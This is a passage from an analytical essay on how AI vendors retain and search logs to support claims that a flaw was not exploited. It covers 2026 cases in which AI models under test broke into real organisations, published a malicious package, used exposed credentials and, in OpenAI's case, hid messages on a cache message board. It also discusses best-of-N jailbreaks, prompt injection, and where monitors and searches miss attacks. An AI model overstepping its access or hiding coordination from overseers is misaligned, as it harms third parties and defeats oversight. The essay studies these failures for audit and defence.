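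Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If a system screens each request separately and keeps no record, these look like hundreds of unrelated questions. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic also wants the data for work on new jailbreaks and false alarms, and that it has promised not to train new models on it.

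A 30-day retention period is short for checking past exploitation. If attackers could use a flaw for 120 days before the vendor fixed it, and the vendor stopped deleting records only on the day of the fix, it would have records from only the last 30 of those days. Assuming even use of the system throughout, that is a quarter of the relevant records. If a search of them with 95% sensitivity found nothing, it would lower a 20% prior probability of exploitation only to about 16%. The vendor would lose another day of relevant records for each day it waited after the fix to stop deleting them.

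The vendor can do much better by stopping deletion as soon as it hears about the flaw. If a researcher reported the flaw 90 days before the fix, the vendor still had the previous 30 days of records and could have kept all 120 days. The same search would then leave a probability of about 1.2%. Suspending deletion for every customer for three months would break many promises, but the vendor could limit the hold to the affected feature. A statement about exploitation should say when the hold began, because that date can matter more than the quality of the search.

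The Fable 5 case shows how little time there may be to search the records. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's ordinary records from June 9 to 12, the days before the government's order, were due for deletion between July 9 and 12, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the model's return. Unless Anthropic preserved them, nobody can now search them for the Amazon technique.

Some records survive longer than 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* exempts data that is subject to a safety investigation or that the law requires it to keep, and Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* relays a report that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. These records help with cases that the safety systems noticed at the time. But new jailbreaks often get past those systems, and the conversations they miss are deleted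 after 30 days. A search a year later could therefore cover every surviving record and still reveal little about the attack in question.

### Why customers objected

TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted employees' use of Fable 5 within days of the release, while company lawyers reviewed the terms. Microsoft was worried about staff sharing confidential information with the model. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

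Some objections were administrative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Other objections were about who may read the records. Strict rules govern access to law firms' privileged documents and drug companies' safety reports, so a reviewer at an AI company may have no right to read them, even to check for an attack.

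These are good reasons, and deletion also protects people from the vendor's own mistakes. A store of prompts from thousands of companies is an attractive target for thieves. But a company that has its records deleted also loses the evidence that would show whether anyone attacked it, unless it keeps a copy.

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic partly relaxed its June data retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers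 can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications, although classifiers still screen their traffic live. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

OpenAI had made a similar offer two weeks earlier. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that looking at single requests isn't enough. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its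 staff can't read the content even when the system flags it. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

Whether it helps to leave the records with the customer depends on who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, the customer is the victim, so it has a strong reason to search, and it also has emails and firewall logs that the vendor lacks. In a jailbreak, the attacker may be the customer or one of its employees, in which case the suspect or the suspect's employer holds the evidence. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so the vendor may not know how far back the records go. To make a claim about all use of a model, the vendor would have to ask each of these customers to search, and report how many did.

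Attackers can also hide in the traffic that zero data retention leaves unlogged. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. If a thief uses the account of a company with zero data retention, the vendor does not store the conversations.

### What OpenAI and Google keep now

Zero data retention is an exception that customers generally have to apply for. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of the use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content left out, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this exclusion for particular customers and models, after written notice to the customer, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It also keeps images that may show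 child sexual abuse, regardless of the contract terms.

Google has several sets of rules. *Abuse monitoring* contains the rules for the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* gives the others, which differ by model. Google uses "Advanced AI" to mean certain models from other companies, including all versions of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra.

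| Service | What the company logs to detect abuse | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
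| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

The 90-day log for most Google models on Google Cloud has the longest retention period in the table, but it is probably the least useful for finding a new flaw. Google may log a prompt there only after a classifier has found something suspicious, so an attack that the classifier misses leaves no prompt in the log. Customers with a negotiated Google Cloud master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. The 30-day log for "Advanced AI" models is much better evidence if someone searches it in time, because it includes the conversations that looked harmless.

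Besides these logs for detecting abuse, a service may store conversations for other reasons. OpenAI's API, for instance, has features that keep a conversation until the customer deletes it. These records can give investigators evidence they would otherwise lack, but users can delete them, and someone who has just jailbroken a model has a good reason to do so.

### Deletion and the law

Privacy law generally encourages shorter retention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and gives people a right to have data erased in many circumstances. Prompts contain a lot of personal data, including data about people who never used the system. The regulation sets no fixed period, and security is a legitimate purpose, so a vendor can argue for keeping logs longer. But the vendor has to justify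 the period, and the chance that it might one day discover a flaw is a weak justification for keeping everybody's conversations for years.

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted. That duty ended in September 2025. The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI had never stored.

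The EU's AI Act pushes the other way, towards keeping records, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 12 says that such systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (the wording is on the European Commission's *Article 12* page).
- Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.
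- Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, as the appliedAI Institute explains.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

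Six months of logs would have covered the whole 120-day window in the example above, even without a hold. Authorities will also be able to demand access to a provider's logs, as datenschutz notizen points out. But the duty would help with few of the flaws in the first table. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so a vendor could still delete the record of a jailbreak after 30 days or never make one. Article 12 requires logging of "events" that make the system's functioning traceable, so the logs may not need to include full prompts and outputs. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, so if customers hold all the records, the provider might have little to keep, which would leave the duty with the customers.

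### Detecting a changed log

Even if the records exist and go back far enough, an outsider has to trust that the vendor hasn't edited them, because a company with the only copy of a log could remove an embarrassing entry before showing it to anyone. Cryptographers have a good solution based on hash functions, which turn any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text changes the code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

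In a hash chain, the logging system computes the code for each entry from that entry and the previous code. A toy version needs only arithmetic. Let the log entries be the numbers 17, 42 and 8. To get each code, multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits, starting from zero:

- The first code is 17.
- The second is 7 × 17 + 42 = 161, which becomes 61.
- The third is 7 × 61 + 8 = 435, which becomes 35.

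The system sends the last code, 35, to someone outside the company. If an employee later changes the 42 to 43, the codes become 17, 62 and 42. If the employee deletes the 42, they become 17 and 27. Either way the chain no longer ends in 35, so the outsider can tell that something changed. With two-digit codes, the employee could easily find an edit that still gives 35. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are so long that finding such an edit is impractical.

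The scheme works only if the outsider receives the codes, because a vendor that keeps them all to itself can change an entry, recompute everything after it and present a consistent chain. The vendor should also send codes often, since it can change an entry unnoticed until it sends the code for it.

A Merkle tree does the same job but is easier to check. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the system hashes each entry, then hashes the codes of A and B together and those of C and D together. It then hashes these two results into a single code, the root, which the vendor publishes. To prove that C is unchanged, the vendor shows the checker C itself, the code of D and the combined code of A and B. The checker recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a log with a million entries, the checker needs only 20 codes besides the entry. Merkle trees suit AI logs because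 someone can verify one conversation without seeing any other customer's.

A vendor could keep such a log and still delete conversations. It could erase each conversation after 30 days and keep only the hash. To prevent anyone from recovering a short prompt by guessing, the vendor could add a random number before hashing and erase that number along with the conversation. The log would later show that an entry had existed, but not what it contained.

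Neither method can show that the system logged an event in the first place. If the second event in the toy log had never produced an entry, the log would contain 17 and 8, and the chain would still be valid but end in 27. Only someone who had already received the 35 could tell from the 27 that an entry was missing.

To find missing entries, a checker has to compare the log with something outside it. This could be billing records, since vendors count usage to charge for it. If a vendor billed for a million requests but logged 990,000, 10,000 are missing from the log. The checker can also do something in the product that should leave an entry and see whether it does.

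### The files that Copilot read without a trace

In July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. The log should record that Copilot accessed the file, but it showed no access if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file in its answer. An employee who was about to leave could have gone through confidential documents this way without the company's records showing it. The access could also go unlogged by accident, so ordinary use may have left gaps in many companies' logs.

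Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on July 4, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", below its top rating, and did not assign a CVE number because customers had nothing to install. It told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the same kind of gap a year earlier.

Customers had nothing to install, but they needed to know that their audit logs from before the fix might be incomplete. A company that had searched those logs for signs of data theft through Copilot, perhaps after reading about EchoLeak in June, could have found none because the entries were missing, and it would have had no reason to doubt the result. A hash chain would have shown no tampering, and the count of conversations would have matched, because only the file access entries were missing.

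### Storm-0558 and the price of a log

Sometimes the vendor makes a record that would show exploitation, but most customers can't see it. In May and June 2023 a hacking group based in China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read email that senior US officials and others kept in Microsoft's cloud. The group used a Microsoft signing key it had obtained to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated, the intruders reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

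The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion in mid-June 2023. Its security team had written an alert for unusual patterns in a log event called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a program opens messages in a mailbox. Only customers who paid for Microsoft's premium audit logging could see this event at the time. A customer on the standard plan could have checked its logs daily and seen no sign of the same intrusion. After criticism from Congress and pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed in July to give standard customers more of these logs at no extra cost, and later doubled their default retention from 90 to 180 days.

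With an AI assistant, too, the customer may be the only party that can tell a strange action from a normal one. A vendor can see that an assistant opened a payroll file, but the customer knows that the user has nothing to do with payroll. If only the expensive plan includes records of tool calls and retrieved documents, customers on the cheaper plan can't make that judgement, and a lack of reports from them is very weak evidence that nobody attacked them.

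Microsoft's own records also didn't show how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that the key had ended up in a crash report, where the intruders found it through an engineer's compromised account. It added that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. In March 2024 it corrected this explanation, saying it had not found a crash report containing the key. The review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

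## How well can a company search its own logs?

A vendor that has kept every record still has to find the few that matter among millions. In 2026, Anthropic described in detail a search for tests in which its own models had broken into outside systems without permission, rather than for users who had exploited a flaw. Anthropic reported that a huge body of logs contained no further serious cases. Like "we found no evidence of exploitation", this is a negative claim that depends on the search's coverage and sensitivity.

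### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the following day.

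All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30 and dated the earliest to April.

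In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was to investigate the incidents, when they found a set that the July review had missed. Claude had internet access in these runs too, and one of them, from January, contained a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had found a password on a third party's machine, used it to take over the system, and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July scan relied on "an agentic search", carried out by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly.

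The July review failed because it didn't cover every run. The 141,006 runs it covered were only those in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and readers of the July post couldn't have known that there were others. Routine checks hadn't caught the January incident either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

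Anthropic could correct the mistake because it still had the January transcripts in August. If these had been customers' conversations under the 30-day rule, they would normally have been deleted by early March, and the fourth incident would probably have stayed unknown.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, through about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. The search had two stages:

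- A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
- Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million.

Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

### Testing the final claim

The wide scan's one real strength was that its first stage looked for the addresses of outside machines. A model can't attack an outside machine without contacting an address, so almost any break-in would leave one in the transcript, however the model described what it was doing. A search for particular phrases would have been much more likely to miss a break-in.

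Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the scan would find others. If we treat them as planted cases, the calculation for seeded tests gives a 95% lower bound on sensitivity of only about 47%, even though the scan found all four. Even that bound is generous, because the searchers already knew what the four looked like. All four also came from the same partner's exercises, so finding them is little evidence that the scan would recognise a break-in that began some other way. Counting runs instead of incidents doesn't help much, because four of the seven runs involved were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company.

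The July search got a fairer, unplanned test when Anthropic happened to find the January incident by another route. The search had found the other three of the four incidents without help. With so few cases, the 95% lower bound on the share of incidents it detects is about 25%. That figure is for the search as a whole, including the effect of missing records.

Suppose you thought there was an even chance that the 481 million transcripts contained one more serious incident. If the wide scan had a 47% chance of catching it, the clean result lowers your estimate to about 35%. If the scan had a 90% chance, your estimate falls to about 9%. I find the 90% detection rate more plausible for incidents that resemble the four known ones, but Anthropic hasn't published anything that would let a reader choose between the two rates.

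Each stage could also miss real incidents. If the first scan flags 90% of them and the review recognises 90% of those, the search finds 81% overall. The review is harder to trust than the scan. Single runs in the known incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so one transcript can be very long. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts Claude escalated or how many of them people read. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand, staff would have had 9,200 to check. An AI reviewer can also be persuaded by what it reads, and Anthropic found that a model's stated reasoning had misled one of the company's monitors.

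Anthropic had the material for a better test. It built simulated versions of the exercises to study the incidents, and in 82% of 150 runs Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a backdoored package or breaking into a third party's system. Staff could have hidden 60 of those transcripts among the 481 million. If the scan had found all 60, the lower bound would have been about 95%, at least for attacks like the simulated ones.

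### "Similar or worse severity"

Anthropic's claim doesn't exclude milder cases or define what counts as milder. Of the four known incidents, Anthropic is most concerned about the malicious Python package. It is less concerned about the January break-in, partly because the model had repeatedly tried to give up the task. If the package sets the standard, another break-in like January's might count as milder.

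Even if the standard is the mildest of the four, the claim doesn't cover a model that reached a stranger's server and tried a password that didn't work. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic did find lesser problems, with models making use of several misconfigured test environments, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

OpenAI (2026) used a similar phrase in a July 28 update on its own incident, the Hugging Face break-in. It said that it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of that incident. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. A reader who saw only the first statement would not have known about these accounts. The next day, Irregular told OpenAI about another incident, in which OpenAI's models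 had reached the public internet from a misconfigured exercise.

Reporters also tend to drop qualifiers like this. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* kept Anthropic's qualifier, saying the company had found no more cases "of comparable or greater severity", but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the wider search had found no cases beyond the four.

### How to search for a jailbreak or an injection

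Anthropic knew that a break-in needed an internet connection. A vendor looking for past use of a jailbreak or prompt injection often has no such trace to rely on, so it would normally combine several methods.

The simplest method is to search every record for an exact match to a distinctive piece of the reported attack, such as a sentence from the jailbreak or the address of the attacker's server. This takes little compute and produces few accidental matches. It also works well when the people or programs involved keep to a fixed habit. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents turned a software cache into a secret message board and consistently began their messages with "zz". OpenAI searched for the name of the cache folder followed by those two letters and found 1,196 transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

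An earlier search had done much worse. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had assembled by looking for signs of the steps of the intrusion. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, so if those 285 were everything the earlier search found, it identified at most about 41% of the attackers.

But a human attacker has no reason to keep a prefix that makes a jailbreak easy to search for. Translating or rewording the jailbreak is enough to defeat an exact match. To find rewordings, a vendor can use a similarity search. An AI model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then scores each pair of lists by their cosine similarity, and the closer the score is to 1, the more alike the texts are.

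Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the problem. Let the known attack be (3, 4), which has length 5:

- A rewording of the attack is (4, 3). Its similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.
- A lecturer's question that quotes the attack is (5, 12), with length 13. Its similarity is (15 + 48) / 65, or about 0.97.
- A new attack that hides the same trick in a story is (12, 5). Its similarity is (36 + 20) / 65, or about 0.86.

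If the vendor flags every message that scores above 0.95, it catches the rewording but also flags the lecturer's message and misses the story. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 catches the story but also flags many more innocent messages.

The vendor can also train a new classifier on the attack and run it over old traffic. Anthropic could have done this with the classifier it built against the Amazon technique. A classifier can learn features that a similarity search ignores, such as whether the model complied. But when there is a lot of traffic, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 million conversations include 100 cases of exploitation, and the classifier flags 95% of those cases and 0.1% of everything else. It finds 95 real cases among roughly 500,000 false alarms. If a second reviewer keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, people still have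 to read about 5,000 conversations to find about 86 real cases. The formula for the remaining risk assumed that investigators follow up every hit, which takes a lot of work at this scale.

Investigators need a credible hit before they can move from searching text to examining accounts. They then look at what else the account behind the hit asked for, whether other accounts share its payment card or internet address, and whether those accounts did anything similar. For an injection, they look for other customers who received the same planted email. This can reveal attacks that no text search would have found.

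Vendors can also study usage without reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, summarises conversations, groups similar ones, and hides groups with too few users. It might show that thousands of people had copied the same jailbreak, but it is a poor way to rule out a single attacker, because the minimum group size that protects ordinary users would also hide the attacker.

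### A search for misuse by people

Anthropic has also searched old traffic for human misuse, after finding a gap in its safeguards. The company hires people through outside vendors to chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking had also switched off the logging of flagged messages, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts.

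Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

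This account is far more informative than "we found no evidence of misuse", because a reader can follow how 1,197 became 62 and look for weak points. The weakest point is the red-teaming group. Anthropic concedes in its report that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person would have had a plausible reason to ask about pathogens, and the review would have put their transcripts in the group that staff only sampled. A clean sample of 30 is consistent with up to about 35 bad transcripts among the 378.

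We also can't tell from the count how many harmful conversations Claude failed to flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because a company that discovers an eleven-month gap in its coverage should become less confident in the rest, even if it finds nothing harmful in the conversations it missed.

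### How often the searchers are wrong

Anthropic later ran some of its existing safeguards over the three incidents from July to see what they would have caught. One was a classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that blocks dangerous actions when the model works on its own. It would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in the Python package incident and 55% in the attack on the company with the fictional target's name, but only 7% in the third incident. The rates varied this much even though the incidents had the same underlying cause, so an average from a few test cases could be badly wrong for the next attack.

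A low detection rate per action matters less in a long attack. If a model takes 50 harmful actions and a classifier has an independent 7% chance of flagging each, the chance of at least one flag is about 97%. A jailbreak may need only one exchange, which would have a 7% chance of being flagged. The attacks in Anthropic's test logs went on for hours, so they were probably easier to find than a customer's brief misuse would be.

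Using AI to review the hits introduces errors. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days. They report that it made mistakes they didn't catch for some time and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have read that much material in the time available. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to analyse the incidents. It warns that its staff could not check all of the graders' outputs and that readers should be cautious about absolute rates from any single classifier.

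Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A reviewer who has just read hundreds of harmless hits may be inclined to dismiss the next one.

Coverage is easier to measure. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of the transcripts were missing small pieces, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of that activity. A vendor could similarly pick 100 charges at random from its billing records and check whether its search had covered the matching conversations.

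Vendors' misuse reports are less useful for judging how well a company can search its own logs. They describe only the accounts a company caught, so they can't show how many it missed. A rise in the number of accounts caught might mean more misuse or a better search.

### Why the text can't settle intent

Calculating any of these error rates requires knowing which conversations were exploitation. This is usually possible for indirect prompt injections, because hidden instructions to, for example, send a company's payroll to a stranger have few innocent explanations. Some cases are borderline, such as a job applicant who hides "recommend this candidate" in a CV, or researchers who attack their own mailboxes. A search for jailbreaks may find mostly borderline cases.

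A request to find a weakness in code reads the same whether it comes from the programmer who wrote the code or from an attacker. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which judge by content alone, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three July incidents, but many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing its assigned exercise. The classifiers were reacting to hacking, which was the task, so they could not have separated the break-ins from the thousands of exercises that went as planned. The Claude Code classifier had the opposite problem in one incident, where it would have blocked only 7% of actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because the attack looked so much like a normal exercise, which the classifier's instructions told it to allow.

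Knowing who wrote a message helps a company judge whether it was a real attack. In the contractor search, about 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, so Anthropic set them aside. The text alone would not have shown that they were harmless, since testers try to write what attackers would write. A vendor knows much less about an ordinary customer. It may have an email address, a payment card and an unverified claim to be a toxicology student.

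The harm in an answer can be just as hard to judge. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons and poisons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said most of the queries were about poisons. It banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not tell the authorities. OpenAI says it alerts the police when it considers a threat credible and real. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

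A reviewer who can only choose between "exploited" and "not exploited" would have trouble classifying those conversations. ChatGPT gave dangerous answers, so its safeguards failed, but nobody has shown that any of these users went on to poison anyone, and some may have been writing crime novels. Choosing "not exploited" because no victim is known would let the vendor report a clean search, while choosing "exploited" would count any novelists as attackers. If a vendor reports the unclear cases as a separate number, as Anthropic roughly did with its handful of ambiguous conversations, readers can see how much the result depends on how those cases are classified.

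## What can outsiders find without the vendor's help?

Nobody outside the vendor can repeat its search, but exploitation can also leave traces in places the vendor doesn't control. A victim may notice a break-in, or a researcher may find a planted instruction on a public web page. What outsiders can see depends on the flaw:

| Outside evidence | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
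| Victims' own logs | Prompt injections that move data, and break-ins by AI agents | Which model was involved, and jailbreaks without an identifiable victim |
| Decoy servers | Attacks on the software around a model, and misuse of exposed models | Flaws in a vendor's hosted model |
| Planted marker data | Theft through prompt injection or leakage between users | How the thief got the data, and jailbreaks |
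| Scans of web pages and mailboxes | Attempts at indirect prompt injection | New wordings, and whether any assistant obeyed |
| Criminal forums | Jailbreaks and injection tools that criminals share or sell | Techniques that attackers keep to themselves |
| Researchers' reports | That a flaw of any kind exists and works | Whether anyone else used it |

### The Hugging Face break-in from both sides

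In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The case is useful because both companies published what they had detected and when, even though it did not involve a user exploiting a flaw.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, a system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged it earlier that week. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was behind the attack, but not which model the agent ran on. It considered a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight one, but neither was right.

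OpenAI had the opposite problem, since it ran the agents but didn't know that they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in August that makes it possible to line up the two sides:

| Date in July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Its agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | The intrusion is under way |
| 16 | | Announces the intrusion |
| 17 | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
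| 19 | Receives an alert about activity in its own research systems | |
| 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacts the company | Replies that it has already replaced two of them, and that an OpenAI hostname appears in its own investigation |
| 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |

On July 17, OpenAI was asking about a break-in that its own models had committed. The alert two days later came six days after the intrusion ended, and it concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. The matching credentials were the companies' first good reason to think they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI would probably have learned of the break-in even if Hugging Face had missed it, because it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. But Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days before that contact.

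The published accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but only the August report makes the order of events clear.

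The dates also need some care because published timelines differ. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact under July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI does. A later technical timeline by Hugging Face starts on July 9, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. The Hugging Face and OpenAI dates are compatible if the first two days were preparation, since Hugging Face counts only about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

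For several weeks, the victim, Hugging Face, was a better source than OpenAI. Fortune (2026) describes Hugging Face's timeline as a 23-page report, published alongside a seven-bullet update from OpenAI. But the timeline drew on more than the victim's own evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, and these were only the actions it could recover. OpenAI also contributed to the document.

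Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. A victim with less expertise might have given up or taken much longer.

### Victims who notice nothing

The intruder at Hugging Face was noisy, taking thousands of actions within days. Quieter access is easier to miss. In its July report on Claude's three incidents, Anthropic said that the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the activity. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and by the calculation used for seeded tests, they are consistent with victims noticing as many as 78% of such incidents. But they show that an AI model can get into a real organisation's systems without anyone there noticing.

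A service may not notice an intruder who logs in with a valid password, because the login looks like the account owner's. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and in two of them they only read data. OpenAI said it was notifying the services but didn't say whether any of them had already noticed. It also found that in May, in unrelated work, its agents had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Hugging Face didn't mention this in its July 16 announcement.

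In May 2026, during a test that Irregular ran, Google's Gemini also entered protected systems at three real organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped each time and that the organisations had been notified. Irregular described a notification in late July. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the case from statements that Google and Irregular gave to the press, because no public technical report from Google was available.

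Google did not announce the incidents at first, reportedly because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Three real intrusions therefore went publicly unreported for about four months, until journalists covered them in September. The sources Raftari used don't name the companies, so a reader can't ask them whether they had noticed anything.

### What decoy servers record

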